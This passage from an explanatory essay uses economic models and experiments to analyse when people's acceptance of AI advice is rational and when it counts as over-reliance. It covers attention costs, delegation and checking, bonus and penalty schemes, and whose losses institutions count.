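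G is the expected gross payoff of someone who starts from a given belief and investigates as much as is worthwhile. Advice changes the belief, but the possible new beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the old one. Advice therefore never lowers the expected gross payoff if G is convex, as V(x) roughly was in the fact-checking experiment. If G is not convex, some AI signal with only two messages will lower the expected gross payoff. In the opening example, G is 9.5 at a belief of 50% and 8 at 20% or 80%, so advice that moves the person from 50% to either of those beliefs lowers G by 1.5.

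Chen and colleagues prove that with two states and adjustable attention, G is always convex, whatever the payoffs and available actions. With three states, G may not be convex. In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients who may have a mild condition, a severe one, or one that treatment makes worse. Not treating always has a payoff of 0, and κ is 1.

| Patient's condition | Share of patients | Payoff from treating | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
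|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | 1 | 44% | 0% |
| Made worse by treatment | 60% | −3 | 1% | 0% |
| Severe | 10% | 3 | 86% | 100% |

The AI identifies every severe case but gives no further information about the other patients. Without the AI, the doctor investigates, which takes an average effort of 0.244 per patient, and gets a gross payoff of 0.364. When the AI is available, the doctor treats the severe cases and stops investigating the rest. The gross payoff falls by 17.6% to 0.300, but the payoff after subtracting effort rises from 0.120 to 0.300. The share of patients who get the better of the two decisions falls from 81% to 70%.

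The doctor used to find many of the mild cases while looking for anyone who would benefit from treatment. Once the AI has removed the severe cases, the doctor can gain only 1 by finding a patient to treat, and treatment would harm twice as many of the remaining patients as it would help, so looking for the mild cases alone isn't worth the effort.

Chen and colleagues prove that advice can't lower accuracy, even with more than two states, if the task is to name the right state, every correct answer earns the same reward, and attention has an entropy cost. If rewards are unequal, advice still can't lower the gross payoff with three states, but it can with four.

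They give a test for these naming problems. Suppose a person is choosing among a set of answers, and a change in belief makes one more answer, n, worth considering. Write w for the reward for correctly naming a state, and E for exp(w/κ). Some AI signal lowers the gross payoff if, at a belief where the new answer enters,

wₙEₙ / (Eₙ − 1) < [Σ wᵢEᵢ / (Eᵢ − 1)²] / [1 + Σ 1 / (Eᵢ − 1)]

The sums cover the answers the person was already considering. The left side reflects what the new answer adds, and the right side reflects what the person loses by paying less attention to the others.

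In their example, someone sorts cases into three serious categories and a routine one. A correct answer is worth 30 for a serious case and 5 for a routine one. Attention takes a lot of effort, with κ at 100. The left side of the condition is then 102.5 and the right side 103.7, so advice can do harm. Without AI, the person always names a serious category and gets 153 cases in 1,000 right. The AI's advice makes "routine" more likely in 80% of cases, and the person then usually gives that answer. With the advice, they get 72 serious cases and 480 routine ones right. The number of right answers more than triples, but the gross payoff falls by 0.6%, a loss that a researcher who counted only right answers would miss.

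The harm can also disappear as advice gets more informative. In another of their examples, the gross payoff is 5.36 without AI, 4.42 with a rough signal and 5.72 when the AI reveals the state. Making advice easier to understand can lower the gross payoff. If interpreting the advice takes enough effort, people ignore it and investigate for themselves. In one such example, the gross payoff is 3.71 when they ignore the advice but 3.47 when they can interpret it without effort.

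### Effort before the AI's result is known

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) applies similar reasoning to creative and cognitive work. In the paper's model, output depends on a worker's effort plus a contribution from skill and AI assistance. If the AI is reliable, the worker puts in only enough effort to reach the most worthwhile level of output. A better AI then replaces effort without reducing output.

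The result changes if the AI sometimes fails and the worker has to decide how hard to work before finding out whether it has. Suppose an unskilled worker can produce an output worth 1 with effort that lowers their payoff by 0.3, and an AI can do the whole job when it works. The effort is useful only if the AI fails. If the AI works 60% of the time, the effort raises average output by 0.4, so the worker should make it, and output is always 1. If the AI works 80% of the time, the effort adds only 0.2, so the worker should leave the job to the AI. Average output then falls to 0.8, but the worker's payoff, net of effort, rises from 0.7 to 0.8.

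Output can also fall when the AI gets better at the task but fails just as often. Writing p(x) for the output from a total input x, Aouad and colleagues show that this depends on

A(x) = −p″(x) / p′(x)

which measures how quickly the return on extra input shrinks. If A rises with x, a more capable AI at first lowers output, because the worker cuts back so much that the lost effort outweighs the AI's help. If A falls with x, as it does when output grows with the logarithm of input, a more capable AI always raises output. The loss disappears if workers can see whether the AI has failed before they decide how hard to work, but not if they can only partly judge its output.

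People who put in less effort can also become less skilled. Suppose an AI raises skilled workers' output from 90 to 95 and unskilled workers' from 60 to 70. If the share of skilled workers falls from 80% to 30% because people practise less, average output falls from 84 to 77.5. Aouad and colleagues find that such a loss can occur when skill depends heavily on effort and fades quickly. They cite a randomised trial in which developers learned a new programming library. Those with AI help were not significantly more productive and scored 17% lower on a later test of their understanding.

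This loss is harder to call rational because workers in the main model consider only the current task, so they may save effort today even if doing so lowers their own future output. However, Aouad and colleagues report that output can also fall when workers take the future into account.

### What would count against these models

Researchers seldom observe directly how burdensome people find effort, so a theorist can explain any single decision to stop or continue investigating by assuming a burden that fits it. But several decisions by the same person can contradict each other, so researchers can use them to test these models.

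In the opening example, someone who investigates without AI must face a cost below 4.5, and someone who stops investigating after seeing 80% accurate advice must face a cost above 1.5. No cost could explain someone guessing when alone but investigating after the advice, because it would have to be both above 4.5 and below 1.5. Varying the value of a right decision provides another test. If investigating costs 3, the advice should lower accuracy only when a right decision is worth between 6.67 and 20. Below that range, the person would have guessed anyway, and above it they should investigate despite the advice. Researchers could estimate the cost from people working alone, then predict when the same people will stop investigating after they see advice.

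Chen and colleagues prove that under entropy costs, advice never lowers the average payoff net of effort. If the gross payoff falls, the cost of effort must therefore fall by at least as much. Evidence that people make worse decisions after advice while working just as hard would refute this version of the theory. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment are an awkward case, because they took about 4% longer with the AI's predictions and were no more accurate on average. They may have spent the extra time reading the predictions, which the theory assumes takes no effort.

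When Chen and colleagues replace entropy with a quadratic measure of uncertainty in the cost function, advice in one example lowers the gross payoff by 22.5% and the payoff after effort by 21.1%. This doesn't contradict Good's result, because the advice isn't entirely free in this version and can increase the effort needed for the investigation the person would otherwise have done. That assumption may suit some mental effort, but not a laboratory test with a fixed price. Because the effect of advice depends on the cost function, a theorist who chose the function only after seeing the data could explain much more than one who chose it beforehand.

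The clearest test is to compare people's accuracy with the AI's. If people know how accurate the AI is, can accept its advice without effort, and earn the same for every right answer, saving effort should never make them less accurate than the AI. When the AI was confident, the fact-checkers spent less time on the statements, as the theory predicts, but they would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI's answers. In the opening example, saving effort can explain a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80%, but not to 75%.

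## Whose gains and losses the benchmark counts

Saving effort benefits the person who would have made it, but a mistake often harms someone else. If the accounts clerk pays a forged invoice without checking it, the employer loses the money. The best amount of checking therefore depends on whose losses go into V, the difference in payoff between a right decision and a wrong one.

Suppose a wrong decision costs the clerk 5 euros in lost bonuses, the employer another 15, and suppliers another 30 because of late payments. As before, a check takes 3 euros' worth of the clerk's time and finds 80% of errors.

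| Whose losses count | V | Invoices worth checking | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's | €5 | None | 20% |
| The clerk's and the employer's | €20 | Low flags | 8.8% |
| The clerk's, the employer's and the suppliers' | €50 | All | 4% |

A self-interested clerk will check nothing. Checking nothing is the best choice in the first row but counts as over-reliance in the other two, although the AI, the clerk and the odds are the same in all three.

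### One decision, two payoffs

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict. A worker can do a task alone, hand it to an AI without checking the result, or hand it over and check. The worker picks the option with the highest personal payoff, and the model scores that choice by the institution's payoff. The worker is fully rational and knows how accurate the AI is.

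In the paper's main example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 for a right answer and loses 6 for a wrong one, so the worker's V is 14. The institution gains 14 or loses 12, so its V is 26. The institution also bears 30% of the worker's effort, for instance through pay. Suppose the effort of doing the task alone lowers the worker's payoff by 2.5.

The accept-or-solve threshold is pH − c/V. For the worker, this is 0.75 − 2.5/14 = 57%, so the worker should accept unchecked answers from any AI that is right at least that often. For the institution, it is 0.75 − 0.75/26 = 72%. If an AI is right 65% of the time, the worker does better by accepting its answers unchecked, but the institution does better if the worker solves the problems instead.

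Checking can make up the difference. Write e for the effort put into checking, from 0 to 1, and α for the worker's ability to check. The chance of finding an error is then

d = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αe)

A worker who finds an error does the task again from scratch, with the usual cost and the usual 75% chance of success. The payoffs from handing over the task are

worker: 3.1 + 2.8d − e

institution: 4.9 + 6.56d − 0.3e

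Finding errors is worth more than twice as much to the institution as to the worker, and the institution bears less than a third of the effort. The first bit of effort raises d at a rate of 2α, so the worker checks only if 2.8 × 2α > 1, which requires an ability α above about 0.18.

The table compares two workers who are equally fast and accurate when working alone.

| Worker | Tasks done right | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
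|---|---|---|---|
| Either, before AI | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Ability 0.15, hands over without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Ability 1, hands over and checks | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Both workers gain from having the AI, but the institution gains only when the second worker, who finds 58% of the AI's errors, has it. A worker with an ability between 0.18 and about 0.37 does some checking but finds too few errors to make the institution as well off as it was before the AI.

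Huang and colleagues also suppose that the institution wants every worker to be worth at least 6.4. The worker with an ability of 0.15 met that standard before AI and now fails it. A slower worker, for whom the task costs 4, was worth only 6.3 before AI but is worth 8.1 with it if their checking ability is 1, so checking ability can matter more than speed.

### Small differences that change everything

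In this model, a worker who gains by handing over one task gains by handing over all of them. A tiny change in cost or ability can therefore switch the worker from doing every task alone to handing them all over. For example, a worker with a checking ability of 0.15 does the task alone when it costs them 1.39, and is worth 7.08 to the institution. At a cost of 1.41, the same worker hands it over unchecked and is worth 4.9.

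An improvement can cause the same kind of switch. Suppose doing the task lowers this worker's payoff by 1. With the original AI, they work alone and are worth 7.2. If the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, they start accepting its answers unchecked, and their worth falls to 6.2. Better checking can also do harm, though much less. As this worker's checking ability rises past about 0.35, they switch from working alone to handing the task over and checking the AI's answers, and their worth falls from 7.2 to 7.0.

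The shift from unchecked to checked delegation is gradual in this example because checking effort starts at zero and grows with ability. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises faster as the worker hands over more of the work, some workers hand over only part of it and the other shifts also become smoother, but the losses to the institution remain. Huang and colleagues chose their numbers to make these effects visible, so the example shows that a rational worker can become worth less with AI, but not how often this happens.

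### Changing what the worker stands to gain

An institution can try to bring the worker's choice closer to its own interests. The table shows how several policies affect the worker with an ability of 0.15 and a task cost of 2.5. Huang and colleagues analyse the second and third policies, and the results for the others follow from their formulas.

| Policy | What the worker does | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
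|---|---|---|---|
| AI without conditions | Hands over, doesn't check | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Institution pays 1 more per right answer | Hands over, doesn't check | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Institution pays 0.2 per unit of checking effort | Finds 2% of errors | 3.10 | 5.02 |
| Penalty for a wrong answer doubles to 12 | Finds 13% of errors | 1.07 | 5.59 |
| No AI | Works alone | 2.00 | 6.75 |

Paying this worker more for right answers only transfers money to them, because the extra reward is too small to make checking worthwhile. Paying for checking helps slightly, but the institution must be able to observe the effort. Even if this worker checked as hard as possible for no extra pay, they would be worth only 6.11, because they would find just 23% of the errors.

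The institution does best by withholding the AI from this worker. That lowers the worker's payoff by 1.1 and raises the institution's by 1.85, so if both payoffs are in money, the institution could compensate the worker and still gain. Doubling the penalty is worse for both than withholding the AI. This assumes that the penalty is blame or a damaged career, which doesn't itself benefit the institution, rather than a fine it collects.

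### A bonus for working without the AI

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, θ, for people who solve a task themselves and get it right. In the accept-or-solve model, the bonus raises the expected payoff from solving by pH × θ, so accepting is at least as good only when

pA ≥ pH + (pH × θ − c)/V

The last term disappears when θ = c/pH. The person then earns, on average, exactly enough to cover the effort, and should accept the AI's answer only when it is at least as likely to be right as their own.

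For a clerk who is right 75% of the time and spends 3 euros' worth of time judging each invoice, the bonus would be 4 euros. V doesn't appear in the formula, so the bonus would be the same whether a mistake cost 2 euros or 2,000. The bonus makes people choose as if only accuracy mattered. Under a low flag, the clerk's own judgment is 10 percentage points more accurate than the AI's. If V is 20 euros, the employer pays an average of 3 euros per invoice for an improvement worth 2 euros. The bonus is worth paying on these invoices only if a mistake costs the employer more than 30 euros.

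An experiment tested the idea with 180 people, 60 for each of three payment schemes. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or sort the photograph themselves. The AI was right on half the photographs.

Nobody had measured c, so the researchers used a rougher method to set the fixed bonus. They assumed people need 20 seconds to solve each photograph, and chose a bonus that would make solving 15 photographs as profitable as accepting all 30 of the AI's answers. The targeted bonus was twice as large but applied only to the half of the photographs on which the AI had low confidence. Participants could earn at most £1.80 from the task under every scheme.

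| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for any right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for solving it correctly | None | 3p | 6p if the AI's confidence was low |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accepted the AI's answer where it tends to beat people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
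| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer of the AI's answers, but accuracy hardly changed. The paper reports the differences in accuracy as highly significant, but its statistical test appears to have counted each participant many times. The overall gain from the targeted bonus was 0.09 standard deviations, which could easily be chance with 60 people in each group. Even the 7.4-point gain where people tend to beat the AI (0.25 standard deviations) could be chance. The falls in acceptance were more than five times as large and are not in doubt.

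By Holstein and colleagues' measure, the lower acceptance of the AI's answers on photographs where it tends to beat people is under-reliance. But accuracy on those photographs rose from 81.4% without a bonus to 87.1% with the targeted one, so many people who chose to solve the task must have ended up with the AI's answer. Some may have worked it out themselves, but a bonus for independent work is hard to enforce when people have already seen the answer. Participants said they chose to solve photographs when they already agreed with the AI, just to collect the bonus.

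The best scheme depends on what the employer wants. The targeted bonus had the highest accuracy per photograph, but participants found it more mentally demanding and seem to have worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs finished gives about 15.4 right answers per person in five minutes for the targeted bonus, 16.3 for no bonus and 17.0 for the fixed bonus. An employer who needs each answer to be right might choose the targeted bonus, while one with a large backlog might choose the fixed bonus, despite the copying. Participants had reason to dislike the targeted bonus, because it halved their pay for right answers on the other photographs.

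Rewarding accuracy alone may not change reliance much. When Jain and colleagues paid fact-checkers a bonus for accuracy, the bonus did not significantly reduce over-reliance or raise overall accuracy, and the AI's help became less useful.

### The price of attention when errors are rare

Paying people for accuracy becomes more expensive as the AI improves. By the checking rule, a clerk whose check costs 3 euros and finds 80% of errors must gain at least 3/(0.8 × (1 − pA)) euros from each error they correct. That is 18.75 euros if the AI is right 80% of the time, 187.50 euros at 98%, and 3,750 euros at 99.9%. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any payment rule based only on measured accuracy, if pay cannot fall below zero, the expected payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI's errors disappear.

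Yin and colleagues' solution is for the employer to plant wrong AI answers in a small share of cases and pay a bonus to anyone who corrects one. If 5% of invoices carry a planted error, a bonus of 75 euros makes a 3-euro check worthwhile, since 0.05 × 0.8 × 75 = 3. The bonuses cost an average of 3 euros an invoice, however accurate the AI is. Workers must not be able to recognise the planted errors, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI really made.

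Planted errors make people check, but the checking may cost more than it saves. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, checking 1,000 invoices costs 3,000 euros and catches 0.8 real errors on average. An employer who loses less than 3,750 euros per error would save money by skipping the checks. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, lists accepting occasional failures as a rational response, along with choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know where to look, as the clerk does with the flags.

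### People who have no say in the decision

An employer can reasonably accept occasional failures if it bears the losses. In a court or a hospital, most of the harm from a mistake falls on the defendant or patient, who chooses neither the AI nor how much its recommendations are checked.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who shares the court's aims but also suffers personally for going against an algorithm's advice and being wrong. Suppose the court counts jailing a harmless defendant as a loss of 1 and releasing one who reoffends as a loss of 3. Release is then the better choice if the risk of reoffending is below 1/(1 + 3) = 25%. If the algorithm recommends jail, and a judge who wrongly overrules it loses another 4 through bad publicity, the judge will release only defendants whose risk is below 1/(1 + 3 +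 4) = 12.5%.

Now suppose the algorithm recommends jailing 100 defendants who each have a 20% risk of reoffending. Releasing them all would give the court an average loss of 60, because 20 would reoffend. The judge jails them all, which gives a loss of 80, because 80 would not have reoffended. The judge's risk of blame has led to over-reliance, even though following the advice saves the judge no effort.

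The blame is lopsided because wrongful jailings stay hidden, since nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In this model, a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than no recommendation. This does not contradict Good's result, because the recommendation changes the judge's payoffs as well as beliefs. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest recommending jail less often, or withholding the recommendation when the algorithm is unsure, so that a judge who releases someone isn't overruling the algorithm.

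The standard is the court's payoff, which may give too little weight to the defendant's loss. Suppose the court counts jailing a harmless person as a loss of 1 and releasing a dangerous one as a loss of 3. It would then jail a defendant with a 30% risk, which is above its threshold of 1/(1 + 3) = 25%. If jailing a harmless person counts as 2 instead, because they may lose a job or a home, the threshold rises to 2/(2 + 3) = 40% and the same defendant should be released. Better incentives for the judge can't resolve this disagreement about how much weight the defendant's loss should get.

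Counting affected people doesn't always favour more checking. To illustrate their model, Huang and colleagues use one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions for 17 patients and took 173 seconds per patient. With the AI, the clinician did so for 15 patients and took 117 seconds per patient. A difference of two patients is far too small to show that the AI lowered accuracy. If the difference were real, the patient whose X-ray was being read would want the slower reading, but patients in the queue might prefer the faster one, because the clinician would get about 12 patients an hour fully right with the AI and 9 alone.

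### Who is to blame

Accepting an AI recommendation can be optimal under the worker's payoff but over-reliance under the institution's. Holstein and colleagues come close to making this point. They grant that workers may reasonably give up a little accuracy to save effort when the stakes are low, but hold that accuracy and fairness must come first in health care and criminal justice, whatever workers prefer.

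The choice of payoff matters most when something goes wrong. An institution that labels a worker's acceptance of an AI recommendation as over-reliance can easily then blame the worker. But the institution usually sets the pay, the workload and the time allowed for each case, and these largely determine whether checking is worthwhile for the worker. If the institution wants more checking, it can make checks easier, pay for them, or not give the AI to people who check badly.

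In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of AI agents based partly on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) warn that people who supervise AI can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures that others helped cause. In their view, supervisors can step in usefully only if they know the system's limits, can see what it is doing, and can control it in time. They recommend that organisations make people responsible for oversight only if they also give them the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. Under the checking rule, more time and training lower c or raise d, but blame alone raises only the worker's V. In the example with the doubled penalty, the worker lost 2.03 and the institution gained 0.69.

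Blame is fairer when a worker had the time and means to check and was paid to do so. Suppose a hospital allows two minutes for each scan when a proper check takes five. A radiologist who accepts the AI's reading and misses a tumour has relied on it too much, judged by the patient's payoff and perhaps by the hospital's. But the hospital ruled out the check when it set the schedule. If the hospital bears too little of the patient's loss to change that schedule, a bonus for its radiologists won't help. The pressure to allow more time then has to come from outside, such as from a court or regulator.
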